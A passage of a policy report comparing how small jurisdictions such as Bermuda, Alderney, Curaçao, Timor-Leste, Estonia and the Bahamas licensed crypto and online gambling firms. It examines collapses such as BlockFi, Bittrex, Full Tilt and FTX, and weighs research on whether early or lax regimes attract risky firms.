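Bittrex ran a crypto exchange from near Seattle. Bittrex Global (Bermuda), a separate company with the same ultimate owners, got a full Bermudian licence in September 2020. In October 2022 the American company agreed to settlements of more than $24 million and $29 million with two US Treasury bodies over sanctions and money-laundering failures. Oliver Linch, who ran the Bermudian company, told Strangeways that it "didn't even exist" when these failures happened, in 2016 and 2017. That was true, but the companies shared owners, and a fit-and-proper check covers owners as well as the company itself.

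Denis Pitcher, the premier's chief adviser on financial technology, had sat on the Bermudian company's board and its risk committee since April 2021. Strangeways found no sign that this influenced the BMA, which decides on licences itself. But the government's main expert adviser on crypto had a duty to one of the firms the policy was meant to attract.

In April 2023 the SEC sued the American company for running an unregistered exchange, and also sued a sister company in Liechtenstein. The American company filed for bankruptcy in May, and in August both companies settled with the SEC for $24 million. Bittrex Global announced in November that it would close, and Bermuda's Supreme Court ordered the Bermudian company wound up in 2024.

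The Bermudian company closed mostly because of the group's trouble in the United States, although thin trading after the 2022 crash can't have helped. Unlike BlockFi, which had lent its customers' assets and lost many of them, it seems to have closed with most of its customers' assets still there. The Royal Gazette's *Court of Appeal sets global precedent on crypto customer protections* reports that about $63 million of these assets went unclaimed. The company's sole shareholder, Bittrex Global Inc, wanted the money.

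The shareholder relied on the exchange's terms and conditions, which purported to transfer ownership of deposited tokens to the company and leave the customer with only a contractual claim. On that reading, the value of any unclaimed deposits could go to the shareholder. For example, if 1,000 customers had $100 each on the exchange and only 600 came forward, the company would pay out $60,000 and could distribute the remaining $40,000 to the shareholder as surplus.

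The Supreme Court rejected this argument, and the Court of Appeal agreed on 10 March 2026. The judges held that the Act requires a licensee to keep customers' assets separate, even if its contract provides otherwise. The assets still belong to the customers, and the liquidators must return them or, if nobody claims them, deal with them as Bermudian law requires. The Supreme Court separately dismissed a challenge to the BMA by the company's owners and former directors.

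The Act improved the outcome for Bittrex's customers by overriding their unfavourable contract, whereas BlockFi's wallet customers happened to have a favourable one. The ruling settles only who owns the assets, and returning small balances to people in many countries is slow and expensive. The ruling may also not be final. *Bittrex seeks final appeal in landmark crypto case* (Shefchik, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Bittrex Global asked the Privy Council in London, Bermuda's last court of appeal, for permission to appeal.

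### Which firms the stages caught

In December 2022 the BMA had 16 licensed digital asset businesses, four with test licences, four with modified licences and eight with full licences. BlockFi and Bittrex both held full licences, and both ended in liquidation. They made up a quarter of the full licensees and an eighth of all licensees.

None of Gibraltar's first 14 crypto licensees is known to have collapsed, but this doesn't show that Bermuda screened worse. If two of the 30 firms in the two places had failed at random, both would have been in Bermuda about 28% of the time. BlockFi was also a lender, which is a riskier business than most of Gibraltar's licensees ran.

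None of the eight firms on test or modified licences is known to have lost its customers' money. But eight is very few, and the firms were small by design, so a failure might not have made the news. The licensing stages probably limited the damage that start-ups could do, but they had no effect on BlockFi, which received a full licence on the day it was incorporated because its parent was already a large company with well-known investors.

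The licensing stages sort firms by how well tested their business is. BlockFi's business was well tested, but it was dangerous because of whom the group lent to. A cap would still have worked, and the BMA could have imposed one because it can put conditions on a full licence. For example, it could have limited the new company to $20 million of customers' money until it had filed a year of accounts, or restricted how much it could pass to its parent. The BMA treated a new subsidiary of a big group as less risky than a new company on its own, which was reasonable in January 2022 but turned out to be wrong.

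### Circle, Coinbase and the rules in 2026

Circle, the American company behind the dollar stablecoin USDC, got a full Bermudian licence in July 2019 and listed its shares in New York in 2025. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, was already a listed company when it got a full licence in April 2023 for an exchange serving customers outside the United States. In October 2026 it appointed a Bermudian, Jeffrey Baron, to run its business on the island, according to The Royal Gazette's *Baron named head of Coinbase Bermuda* (2026).

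Coinbase and Circle have been sound so far, but that is weak evidence of the BMA's judgement, since many regulators had already examined them. BlockFi also looked respectable when it applied. The more useful difference is in what the firms do with customers' assets. Coinbase mostly holds them for the customer, and Circle keeps reserves against its tokens, while BlockFi lent customers' assets out. Circle's token, USDC, fell below 90 cents in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion of USDC's reserves. The token recovered within days, after the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

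Since the failures, the number of firms has grown quickly. The Royal Gazette counted 45 licensed digital asset businesses, including the exchange Kraken, in April 2026, nearly three times the number in 2022. Chambers, which includes firms in the BMA's test programmes, puts the total at more than 50 in June. New firms are still getting full licences, the top class. The trading firm STS Digital got one in the year to September 2026, according to *STS Digital wins fourth award in a year* (Shefchik, 2026).

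The jobs have been slower to come. Arbitrade alone had promised hundreds, but in 2021 an official survey found 16 jobs related to financial technology and firms under the Act, 12 of them held by Bermudians. The next year an industry group estimated about 50.

The BMA has tightened the rules in several ways that bear on the failures:

- Custody rules in force since February 2025 require firms that hold customers' crypto to move it into a separate client account as soon as possible, and to have an outside expert review their controls each year.
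- Applicants for any licence must submit a wind-down plan. For a full licence it has to be detailed, covering what would trigger a closure, how long it would take, what it would cost and how customers would get their assets back.
- The BMA sets minimum net assets and liquidity for each firm when it grants the licence. Bermuda is closer to Gibraltar here than to Malta, whose 2018 law fixed one capital figure for every exchange.
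- Guidance from November 2024 expects issuers of single-currency stablecoins to hold safe, liquid assets worth at least as much as the tokens in circulation, and to have the total confirmed every month.

The custody rules also determine who bears a shortfall if a firm fails. Suppose a custodian owes $6 million to customers in one account and $4 million to customers in another, but the second account holds only $2 million. The liquidators pool the remaining $8 million and pay every customer 80% of what they are owed. Customers still lose $2 million in total, but pooling is fairer because otherwise the first group would be repaid in full and the second would get only half, just because the firm happened to take the money from their account.

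These rules would have helped Bittrex's customers, who had to go through two courts to establish that the assets were theirs. The rules would probably have done much less for people with BlockFi interest accounts. Lending is a separate licensed activity in which the firm takes a customer's tokens and promises to return equivalent ones later, so the customer's protection depends on whether the firm can repay. Stricter capital requirements and tighter limits on the firm's largest loans would address that, and the BMA can set both firm by firm. Because it does so in private, outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

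The BMA is also trying to detect problems sooner. In November 2025 it announced a pilot in which software continuously checks a stablecoin's reserves and reports to the regulator, so the BMA does not have to wait for a monthly or annual return. So far the pilot runs only on a test network with no real money. The software could catch a missing reserve within hours, but only if the data about the reserve is accurate, and evidence such as Arbitrade's vault receipt can be misleading.

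At Davos in January 2026, Burt, Circle and Coinbase announced a plan to make Bermuda a "fully on-chain national economy", in which shops, employers and government departments would use regulated stablecoins for everyday payments. Losses from Bermuda's licensees have so far fallen mostly on customers abroad. If the plan succeeds, Bermudians will hold these tokens too, which would give the government a stronger reason to want strict supervision. The BMA would also have to supervise two companies that the island's payments and the premier's best-known policy depend on.

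## Comparison cases: Alderney, Curaçao, Timor-Leste, Estonia and the Bahamas

Malta lost eleven gambling licensees after Italian mafia cases, and two of the 16 crypto licensees that Bermuda had in 2022 went into liquidation. Those records are hard to judge without knowing how other places did in the same industries. The five places in the table each differ from the report's main four in a useful way. All five are known for something that went wrong, so they can help explain how regimes fail, but not how often.

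| Jurisdiction | Residents | What it licensed | Main difference from the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alderney | About 2,000 | Online gambling, from around 2000 | Frequent inspections, but no duty to keep players' money apart |
| Curaçao | About 155,000 | Online gambling, from 1993 | Private companies handed out the licences |
| Timor-Leste | 1.3 million | Online gambling, with a digital zone from December 2024 | Came late, with little capacity to supervise |
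| Estonia | 1.3 million | Crypto, from 2017 | Licensed firms by the hundred |
| The Bahamas | About 400,000 | Crypto, from 2020 | Hosted the headquarters of FTX |

### Alderney and Full Tilt Poker

Alderney, one of the Channel Islands, had 51 gambling licensees at the end of 2011. Its regulator had 18 staff and inspected each active licensee about once a year, according to the Alderney Gambling Control Commission's *2011 Annual Report & Accounts* (2012). At that time the Isle of Man planned roughly one visit every three years.

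Full Tilt Poker, which took American players as PokerStars did, got its Alderney licences in 2007. The regulator required every licensee to hold more cash than it owed its players, and to have total assets at least 25% greater than its liabilities. But a licensee could keep players' money in the same bank account as its own. An official told Casino City, for *Full Tilt didn't violate license by commingling funds* (2011), that firms only had to disclose whether they did this, and that Full Tilt had disclosed it. According to Card Player's *New Rules At Alderney Gambling Control Commission*, however, Full Tilt claimed to keep the money separate and lied to the regulator.

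Either way, the regulator depended on figures the company sent it every quarter. A firm can inflate a figure for total cash more easily than it can fake the balance of an account that holds only customers' money.

On Black Friday in April 2011, American prosecutors moved against PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker. PokerStars paid its players within weeks, but Full Tilt could not. The Alderney regulator opened an investigation five days after the indictment and suspended the Full Tilt group's licences on 29 June. In the ten weeks between, Full Tilt kept taking deposits from players outside the United States. The regulator adjourned its hearing for several weeks in case someone rescued the company. On 29 September it found 17 allegations proved, revoked the licences of three companies in the group and suspended the licence of the fourth for six months.

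The regulator attributed the missing money to theft by a third party and to secret seizures by the American authorities, both of which Full Tilt had concealed. American prosecutors alleged that the company had also used players' money to help pay its owners more than $400 million in dividends. Its chief executive, Raymond Bitar, pleaded guilty in 2013.

The regulator asked Peter Dean, a former chairman of Britain's Gambling Commission, to review its conduct. He called its actions "appropriate, timely and fair". The last annual inspection was in October 2010, six months before the indictment. The BBC's *Full Tilt report exonerates Alderney gambling regulator* quotes Dean's explanation that an inspection "is not designed to uncover fraud". He also concluded that Alderney had not relaxed its standards to win such a famous company.

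Dean's report contains some evidence on the other side. The regulator had trouble finding out who owned Full Tilt's associated companies, and the method it accepted was "less than ideal", according to Card Player's *Alderney Regulation 'Appropriate' in Full Tilt Poker Saga*. The regulator dealt with the group largely through the group's own lawyers. When the press reported an American criminal investigation in early 2010, the regulator asked Full Tilt about it, and the company blamed rumours spread by rivals. Mondaq's *Alderney Gambling Control Commission Releases the Dean Report* notes that Dean did not say whether the regulator made its own enquiries.

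Dean was probably right that the regulator followed its procedures, but the procedures were supposed to ensure that players could withdraw their money and failed to do so.

Under its 2012 settlement, PokerStars took over its competitor Full Tilt's debt to players outside the United States. The Justice Department paid Full Tilt's American players out of money that PokerStars had forfeited. By April 2017, six years after the indictment, it had paid about $118 million on 44,320 claims, or roughly $2,700 per claim, according to *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Compensation Program For Absolute Poker Victim Players*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Two of the three sites, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker, could not repay their players when prosecutors acted against them.

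In 2012 Alderney began to require separate accounts for players' money, though the regulator could waive the rule.

### Curaçao's master licences

Curaçao, a Caribbean country within the Kingdom of the Netherlands, began licensing offshore gambling in 1993, eight years before the Isle of Man's Act. Four private companies came to hold master licences and issued their own sub-licences. These companies collected the fees and also decided which operators received sub-licences. Malta also used private agents to screen crypto firms, but its regulator made the final decision.

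As a result, more than 12,000 operators worked under the four licences, according to an estimate by the Asian Racing Federation, a body of horse-racing authorities, cited by the Sports Integrity Initiative (2022). One of them was 1xCorp, the company behind the betting brand 1xBet, which had a sub-licence from the master licensee Cyberluck. A foundation representing players sued over unpaid winnings of more than 1.5 million guilders, or about $840,000. In 2022 an appeal court declared 1xCorp bankrupt, and a further appeal failed. The brand continued to operate from the island and to sponsor the football club Barcelona, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Russian gambling company bankrupt but still in business in Curaçao*.

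Curaçao has also faced allegations of money laundering. Davidson, a journalist who investigated a gambling empire in Northern Cyprus, reports that its former finance manager, Cemil Önal, described Curaçao as a place to set up gambling businesses without anyone asking where the money came from. Curaçao's prosecutors eventually reached a settlement with online casinos that had not verified players' identities. The Public Prosecutor's Office says in *Public prosecutor reaches settlement with online casinos* that this was the first time the island's online gambling industry had been held to account under the identification law.

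The Netherlands made gambling reform a condition of its financial support for Curaçao during the pandemic. A new law took effect on 24 December 2024, abolished the master licences and put a public regulator, the Curaçao Gaming Authority, in charge of licensing every operator. Menary and Kunti (2026) describe the new system in *The island that licenses illegal betting around the world*. An operator pays €47,450 a year and no tax on gaming revenue, so one that keeps €10 million from its players pays about 0.5% of it. Adding another website to a licence costs €250. The Authority had awarded 617 licences by late July 2026 and had fewer than 30 staff of its own. A rule that licensees must have a real presence on the island will not apply until April 2027.

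In 2024, before the new law took effect, an adviser on the reform told an undercover reporter from Swedish radio that Curaçao made "lower demands" than Sweden on responsible gambling and money laundering. She says the broadcaster gave her no chance to reply, but its producer disputes this. Menary and Kunti found one licensee that accepted only customers with Iranian telephone numbers, although Iran bans gambling.

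In September 2026 several news organisations published findings from licensing files that a security researcher had obtained by hacking the Authority's system. Assessors had repeatedly raised serious questions about an applicant, received vague answers and still recommended a licence, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Investigation*. Some declared owners seemed too poor to own the businesses in their names, which suggests they were nominees. The Authority did not dispute issuing licences while such questions were open, but argued that operators needed time to move to the new rules and that rejecting each one over any uncertainty would have been wrong. Marcel Pheijffer, a Dutch professor of forensic accountancy, replied that a regulator should investigate before it approves.

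Pheijffer has the better argument when it is unclear who owns the firm. A regulator can give a firm a few months to supply a missing policy document, but nobody can judge whether an unknown owner is honest.

The new system has done some good. The Authority's enforcement register from September 2026 lists 31 licences that the Authority itself revoked. The Authority does not settle players' disputes. Casino Guru, a mediation site, received 2,316 complaints about Curaçao casinos in a year and reports that more than 80% end in a resolution. But 281 of the 665 entries in the Authority's main register were still under assessment, and 276 of those had passed their printed expiry date, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *42% of Curaçao Online Gaming Licences Remain 'Under Assessment'*. *Curaçao Keeps Licensing Without Its Portal* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Authority scrapped its hacked licensing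 portal in October and went on adding licences without it. Interim rules due by 9 October had not appeared.

### Timor-Leste's digital zone

Timor-Leste, one of the world's poorest countries, entered this business late. In December 2024 the government of Oecusse, a part of the country surrounded by Indonesian territory, opened a free trade zone called the Oecusse Digital Centre. The country also had a national licensing system for online gambling.

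On 25 August 2025, less than nine months later, police raided a hotel in Oecusse and found SIM cards and satellite internet equipment, which are common in online scam operations. They detained more than 30 foreigners, according to Khaosod English's *UN Report Says Scam Centers Are Spreading in East Timor* (2025). The next month, the UN crime office, UNODC, published an alert about criminal groups that enter weak jurisdictions as foreign investors.

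The Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission's *UNODC Release Southeast Asia and the Pacific Organised Crime Threat Alert* (2025) summarises the case, in which UNODC linked the hotel to businesses in the digital centre and to the 14K Triad, a Chinese organised crime group. This network overlapped with a technology company that the government had chosen to lead its national digital identity project. A close associate of that company's chairman reportedly owned a licensed gambling company linked to more than 50 suspicious gambling websites.

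The chairman had been convicted in Singapore over stolen personal data and banned from the Isle of Man's gambling sector. These details match the owner of Metagrow Solutions, a former Isle of Man licensee. If he is the same man, he got past a well-established regulator as well as a new one. Online gambling businesses can move easily, so an owner removed by one regulator can look for another that knows less about him.

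Timor-Leste's lawmakers voted to revoke every existing online gambling licence and to block new applications. They reacted much faster than Curaçao, but this was easy because the industry had barely started there. The raid also came early, and there is no known total for victims' losses or for money returned to them. Tatoli (2026) reports that in July 2026 UNODC still described Oecusse and its digital centre as particularly vulnerable to groups that want to copy the scam compounds of neighbouring countries.

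According to The Diplomat's *Is Organized Crime Infiltrating Timor-Leste's Government* (2025), scam groups look for places where officials will ignore them or lack the means to stop them. A poor country with a new zone could suit them even if all its officials were honest.

### Estonia's crypto licences

Estonia has about as many people as Timor-Leste, but it is an EU member with a strong reputation for digital government. It began licensing crypto firms in November 2017, before Gibraltar, Malta and Bermuda. The licence was cheap and dealt with money laundering, so it did little to establish whether a firm could repay its customers. By 2020 there were about 1,400 licences.

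Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which issued crypto licences, warned about the risks in 2018. It concluded in *A Survey of Service Providers of Virtual Currency* (2020) that the rapid growth in providers had increased the risk of crime. Parliament tightened the law that year, requiring crypto firms to check customers as thoroughly as financial institutions do. The Unit withdrew more than 1,000 licences in 2020, leaving about 400. Veiko Tali, the finance ministry's top civil servant, explained that many of the firms had little connection to Estonia and served customers in remote countries.

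The clear-out did not keep bad firms out. On 27 November 2020, two weeks before Tali's announcement, the Unit licensed Garantex, the Russian exchange that also appears in Gibraltar's Globix case. Fifteen months later it withdrew the licence after finding that Garantex had handled money connected with crime, according to the Estonian Financial Intelligence Unit's *Garantex Europe OÜ lost right to provide virtual currency services*. The Unit later acknowledged that the first round of amendments had not been enough.

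Parliament tightened the law again in March 2022, with much higher capital requirements. By 1 May 2023, 389 more licences had gone and 100 were left, according to Fintech Baltic's *100 Active Authorisations in Estonia for Providing Virtual Asset Services*. Firms gave up about half of the 389, and the Unit revoked the rest. (Published counts for the period in between range from 381 to about 650, perhaps because one firm could hold several licences.)

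The 100 that remained were about 7% of the 1,400, close to the share of Malta's crypto companies that obtained a licence. The two shares are only roughly comparable, because Estonia issued new licences in the meantime. But both countries seem to have attracted firms that mostly could not or would not meet serious conditions. Malta applied the conditions before it licensed anyone, whereas Estonia licensed the firms first, which let them show customers and banks an EU country's licence for up to five years. Customers of a firm that lost its licence had to recover their money from the firm itself.

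### The Bahamas and FTX

The Bahamas passed its crypto law, the Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, in 2020. FTX Digital Markets, the Bahamian company of the exchange FTX, incorporated on 22 July 2021, according to the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *SCB Issues Statement on Transfer Motion* (2022). It received its licence by the end of September. Quedex, a far smaller exchange, had waited 15 months for a licence in Gibraltar.

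At the end of 2022, the Commission's register listed two directors for the licensee, Bankman-Fried and Ryan Salame, another senior FTX executive. On this evidence, the board had no member from outside the group who could object if it misused customers' assets.

FTX's customers tried to withdraw their money in early November 2022, and a rescue by Binance fell through on 9 November. The next day the Securities Commission of The Bahamas suspended the company's licence, froze its assets and asked the Supreme Court to appoint a provisional liquidator. Press reports suggested that FTX had passed customers' assets to Alameda Research, its trading affiliate. The Commission said this would have been "without client consent and potentially unlawful", The Block's *Bahamas securities regulator freezes FTX assets* reports, so it understood the law to require customers' consent for such a transfer. "Potentially"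 is a weak word for a breach of a basic safeguard, though the Commission may just have been careful about facts it had not yet established. A 2024 Act set out custody duties in more detail.

On 12 November, under a court order, the Commission moved the company's tokens into a wallet it controlled (Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *SCB Assumes Control of Assets of FTX Digital Markets Ltd* (2022)). It later valued them at more than $3.5 billion. FTX's new American managers valued them at under $300 million, because most were FTX's own token, for which there was little demand left.

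Like the regulator in Alderney, the Commission acted within days once the trouble was public, but by then the money had gone. Most of what customers recovered came from the administrators of FTX's bankruptcy in the United States, who sold the group's investments as markets rose. In October 2024 an American judge approved a plan to pay creditors owed $50,000 or less, who made up 98% of the total, about 119% of their claims. The claims were fixed at November 2022 prices, as BlockFi's were, and bitcoin's price had nearly quadrupled since then. Customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their assets from February 2023, without waiting for the American plan, because Japanese law had made the company keep those assets separate from its own.

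### Earliness, laxness and size

Passing a law early does not seem to attract criminals. Timor-Leste had plenty of warnings from other countries' experience, yet a scam network was operating there within months of the zone's opening. Curaçao, the earliest of all, did badly for three decades, long after online gambling had stopped being new. Estonia is the best evidence that being early has drawbacks, because it wrote its first law before anyone knew what a crypto licence should require and then needed two rounds of amendments to fix it.

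Lax regulation has a clearer effect, mainly on which firms get in. Curaçao and Estonia made licences easy to get and ended up with hundreds of firms whose owners or business they barely knew. Strict entry checks are not enough on their own, as the Isle of Man found with King Gaming. Alderney's frequent inspections also did not make up for its lenient rule on players' money.

Large countries with strict regulators have failures too. Britain's Gambling Commission licensed Football Index, a site where customers bought "shares" in footballers that paid dividends based on the players' performance. It collapsed in March 2021 with about £90 million of customers' money in open bets. The protected account covered only their cash balances, a small fraction of that sum. An independent review commissioned by the government found that the Commission should have responded better to a novel product.

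A small population is less of a handicap than having too few regulatory staff for the number of firms. Alderney had about three licensees for each member of the regulator's staff in 2011, and Malta has about two. Curaçao has more than 20. To match Alderney's ratio, Curaçao would need about 220 staff, at least seven times as many as it has.

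## What separated the good outcomes from the bad

The worst case in each jurisdiction has a different explanation, from a hidden owner at Betuniq to a parent company's lending at BlockFi. The table compares 22 firms from eight jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Firm | Licensed there | Outcome | Who found the problem first | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | Uniq Group (Betuniq) | Yes | Criminal control, according to prosecutors | Foreign authority | Italian treasury |
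| Malta | Titanium Brace Marketing | Yes | Collapse | Customer | Player in Austria |
| Malta | Okcoin Europe (OKX) | Yes | Weak money-laundering checks | Home authority | Nobody known |
| Malta | Binance | No | Traded on Malta's name | Foreign authority | Nobody known |
| Isle of Man | PokerStars | Yes | Broke American law | Foreign authority | The company |
| Isle of Man | King Gaming | Yes | Criminal control, according to a Chinese court | Foreign authority | Investors in China |
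| Isle of Man | Metagrow Solutions | Yes | Criminal owner | Foreign authority | People whose data he conspired to obtain |
| Isle of Man | Boldwood Software | Yes | Owner associated with criminals | Home authority | Nobody known |
| Isle of Man | Celton Manx | Yes | Weak money-laundering checks | Home authority | Nobody known |
| Gibraltar | PartyGaming | Yes | Broke American law | Foreign authority | Shareholders and a founder |
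| Gibraltar | 888 | Yes | Endangered problem gamblers | Foreign authority | British customers |
| Gibraltar | Huobi | Yes | Operated illegally in Malaysia | Foreign authority | Nobody known |
| Gibraltar | Quickbit | Yes | Weak customer checks | Home authority | Nobody known |
| Gibraltar | Globix | No | Collapse | Customers | Investors, many of them local |
| Bermuda | BlockFi International | Yes | Collapse | Foreign authority | Customers, who missed a price rise |
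| Bermuda | Bittrex Global (Bermuda) | Yes | Closure | Foreign authority | Nobody known |
| Bermuda | Uulala | For one token sale | Misled investors, according to the SEC | Press | Investors |
| Bermuda | Arbitrade | No | Fraud, according to an Ontario tribunal | Press | Token buyers abroad |
| Alderney | Full Tilt Poker | Yes | Collapse | Foreign authority | Players, some for six years |
| Curaçao | 1xCorp | Sub-licence | Bankruptcy over unpaid winnings | Customers | Players |
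| Estonia | Garantex | Yes | Handled criminal money | Home authority | Victims of the crimes |
| The Bahamas | FTX Digital Markets | Yes | Collapse through fraud | Press | Customers |

Of the 18 firms in the four main jurisdictions, 15 held a licence or, in Uulala's case, permission for a token sale. As far as the public record shows, foreign authorities found the problem first at nine of the 15, home authorities at four, and the press and a customer at one each. Somebody other than the firm and its owners is known to have lost out in seven of the 15 cases, and home authorities found none of those first. Perhaps they stepped in before anyone was hurt in the four cases they did find, or perhaps an inspector reading a firm's files notices missing paperwork more easily than fraud. Celton Manx had held its licence for 16 years and Quickbit had already stopped operating in Gibraltar, which favours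 the second explanation.

The list is hand-picked, so it can't give a failure rate. It leaves out the sound firms and the crooks whom regulators turned away, because neither tends to make the news. American prosecutions do make the news, so the list probably overstates the share of problems that foreign authorities found. Some of the outcomes are still allegations; the Isle of Man, for instance, has charged nobody over King Gaming.

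### The attraction argument

The argument that first-mover regimes attract risky actors has four premises:

1. Firms prefer to be based where the rules are weaker.
2. Risky firms gain more from weak rules than sound firms do.
3. Small regulators can't tell the two apart.
4. Governments that need the money are reluctant to refuse anyone.

If all four premises hold, a small jurisdiction with a new law ends up with more than its share of bad firms, whether or not the law is early.

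### Do firms go where the rules are weaker?

*Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech* (2025) argues that it is no coincidence that prominent fintech companies have their legal headquarters in countries with weaker regulation. Its two examples are FTX in the Bahamas and Binance, which it describes as "apparently registered in Malta" but which never held a licence there.

Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, tested whether traders leave when a government acts. They looked for unusual trading in bitcoin and ether on 56 exchanges right after each of dozens of regulatory events in six large markets. They ran hundreds of versions of the model and found almost no effect. In *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), they concede that little follows from a null result. Some of their estimates for American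 events are so imprecise that they can't rule out either a complete stop in trading or a doubling of it.

*The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) argues that traders don't switch exchanges even though they easily can, so governments should worry less about losing businesses that are harder to move. But an exchange bears most of the cost of a licensing rule and a trader very little, so the exchange has a much stronger reason to leave.

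*Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, a working paper, finds that prices, transaction volumes and user numbers react substantially to regulatory news. News about bans and securities law has the most negative effect, while news of legal frameworks written for crypto coincides with strong gains. The paper disagrees with Feinstein and Werbach mainly about volumes, since they also found that world prices fell in some models. The gains suggest that many investors welcome rules, which Malta and Gibraltar were offering.

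Token offerings, in which a company sells new tokens to the public, are more relevant here because the issuer chooses where to register. Asian Legal Business describes an American entrepreneur who sold his trading platform's tokens from the Seychelles, one of many founders who moved as regulators took more interest. The destinations were also known for low taxes, so avoiding strict regulation was not the only reason to move.

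In July 2017 the SEC concluded that one project's tokens were securities, which put many other offerings at risk of breaking American law. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted token offerings by region from 2014 to 2021. Europe's average rose from 2.6 a month before the decision to 18.7 after it, while the average in the seven other regions rose from 0.5 to 2.7. Europe's increase was therefore larger by about 14 offerings a month. That gap drops to 5.7 when they exclude Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, so those six hubs account for about three fifths of it.

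The same counts may also reflect market growth more than relocation. Europe had 43% of the world's offerings before the decision and 50% afterwards. The market grew about sixfold, so the region that was already largest would have gained the most offerings even if no issuers had moved. North America's count also rose slightly more than the counts in its comparison regions, which would be unexpected if American issuers were leaving. Sharma and colleagues still find an effect when they model proportional growth, but they make no strong causal claim.

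The best evidence against the premise that early licensing attracts risky firms comes from *How Regulations Affect Startup Locations* (Zhou and Kim, 2021). It studied 4,380 offerings from 2017 to 2019 and found that countries with rules for token offerings were more likely to keep and attract projects, especially high-quality ones. *Trust, regulation, and initial coin offerings* (Shrestha, Thewissen and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that countries with stronger institutions had more offerings and raised more money. An early law may therefore attract good firms because it gives them rules when other countries have none.

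### Which firms gain most from weak rules

In September 2017 China and South Korea banned token offerings. In *Ban, Boom, and Echo!*, Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker used ratings from a website that reviewed offerings to study what happened next in up to 108 other countries. The number of low-rated offerings rose 133% in the short term, while the number of high-rated ones barely changed. The number of low-rated offerings then fell by 45% a quarter.

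This supports the premise that weaker firms respond most to regulation, but relocation doesn't fully explain the response. Bellavitis and colleagues think founders everywhere hurried to sell before their own governments followed China. The money raised did not jump, so investors seem not to have joined the rush. China's ban was also a single event near the peak of a boom. The study controls for the bitcoin price, but anything else that changed worldwide that autumn could look like an effect of the ban.

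Betuniq and King Gaming fit the Manx Financial Intelligence Unit's view that some criminals prefer a licence from a reputable place. Each group needed its regulator to miss who was behind it, but did not need weak written rules.

### Whether small regulators can refuse

The Maltese and Manx authorities both approved firms whose owners they had not identified or had not investigated enough, which is the best evidence that small regulators can't screen firms. The best evidence against that claim is Gibraltar, where none of the 14 early crypto licensees is known to have collapsed. The Arbitrade case also counts against it, because Bermuda's officials could have found the same warning signs that a journalist did.

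Larger countries don't always do better, as the cases of TGP Europe and Football Index showed in Britain. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) reports that evaluators had rated 138 jurisdictions on the international standard for crypto firms by April 2025, and only 40 were largely compliant.

Gibraltar is also the best counterexample to the premise that relying on an industry's money makes a government regulate it less strictly. It depends on gambling more than Malta or the Isle of Man does, yet it has had no known case comparable to Betuniq or King Gaming. A government that earns a lot from a good reputation also has more to lose from a scandal. Malta courted crypto companies but licensed few of them, and the Isle of Man has become stricter since 2024 even though its regulator now has a funding gap.

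A government's need for revenue may matter more after it has licensed a firm, because closing a large licensee means losing existing jobs and taxes, while refusing an applicant only means forgoing income it never had. Malta's small fines and the Isle of Man's praise for PokerStars both fit this explanation.

### Rival explanations

The industries may simply have been risky everywhere. Moore, Christin and Szurdi (2016), in *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure*, followed 80 bitcoin exchanges that operated between 2010 and March 2015, and 38 of them closed. In the 16 closures where they could establish what happened to customers, five exchanges repaid everyone, five repaid part and six repaid nothing. An exchange that lost customers' funds through a theft, a scam or negligence had about 13 times the odds of closing in the same quarter. The score of its home country's money-laundering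 controls made no significant difference to the odds of closing.

Mukherjee and Moore, in *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)*, repeated the exercise with 822 exchanges up to 2022 and found that 40% had closed. Being headquartered in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made no significant difference either. Exchanges that accepted American customers had 48% higher odds of closing, perhaps because doing so brought them under American regulators.

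By comparison, only two of the 30 crypto licensees counted earlier in Gibraltar and Bermuda ended in liquidation. This comparison favours the two territories, because the exchange studies also count orderly closures and cover more small firms. Neither study records which exchanges held a licence, and the money-laundering score is a crude substitute for that information. Malta scored 33.7, almost the same as the United States (34.3) and far above Japan (22.7), where the exchange Mt. Gox failed.

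*Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares regulated exchanges with unregulated ones. Wash trading means trading with oneself to make a market look busy. The researchers checked trades on 29 exchanges for statistical signs of fabrication, such as too few round numbers or an unnatural spread of first digits. Trading on regulated exchanges looked normal, but on unregulated ones fake trades averaged over 70% of reported volume, which also moved those exchanges up the rankings that customers consult. Risk therefore varied across the industry. However, only three of the 29 exchanges were regulated, and honest firms may have been more willing to seek a licence. The study also measured faked trading, not whether exchanges collapsed while holding customers' money.

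Closer scrutiny also uncovers more scandals. The Isle of Man has published many more enforcement cases since 2024, and Curaçao's doubtful licence files became public only through a hack. Counting scandals therefore makes a regulator that publishes its findings look worse than one that doesn't. But scrutiny mostly explains when a case came to light, not why the harm occurred. King Gaming's victims, for example, had already lost their money when police raided the company.

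How fast a jurisdiction issued licences seems to have mattered more than how early it started. Estonia and Gibraltar began licensing crypto firms within about two months of each other, but by 2020 Estonia had about 1,400 licences, most of which it soon withdrew, and Gibraltar had 13 licensees. A regulator can't examine 1,400 owners closely in three years, especially if most of their customers are abroad. Lax entry rules also partly cause fast growth, so the two explanations overlap. Slow growth doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since Bermuda had only 16 licensees when one of them, BlockFi, failed.

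### Which rules made a difference

The evidence is strongest for segregating customer funds, because in three cases two groups of customers faced the same shock with different protection. PokerStars' players fared better than Full Tilt's, FTX's Japanese customers fared better than most of its others, and BlockFi's wallet customers fared better than those with interest accounts. PokerStars was also richer than Full Tilt, so segregation may not fully explain the first difference. The other two comparisons avoid this problem because each is between customers of the same corporate group. Segregation did not keep bad firms out, but it made a large difference to who bore the losses when one failed.

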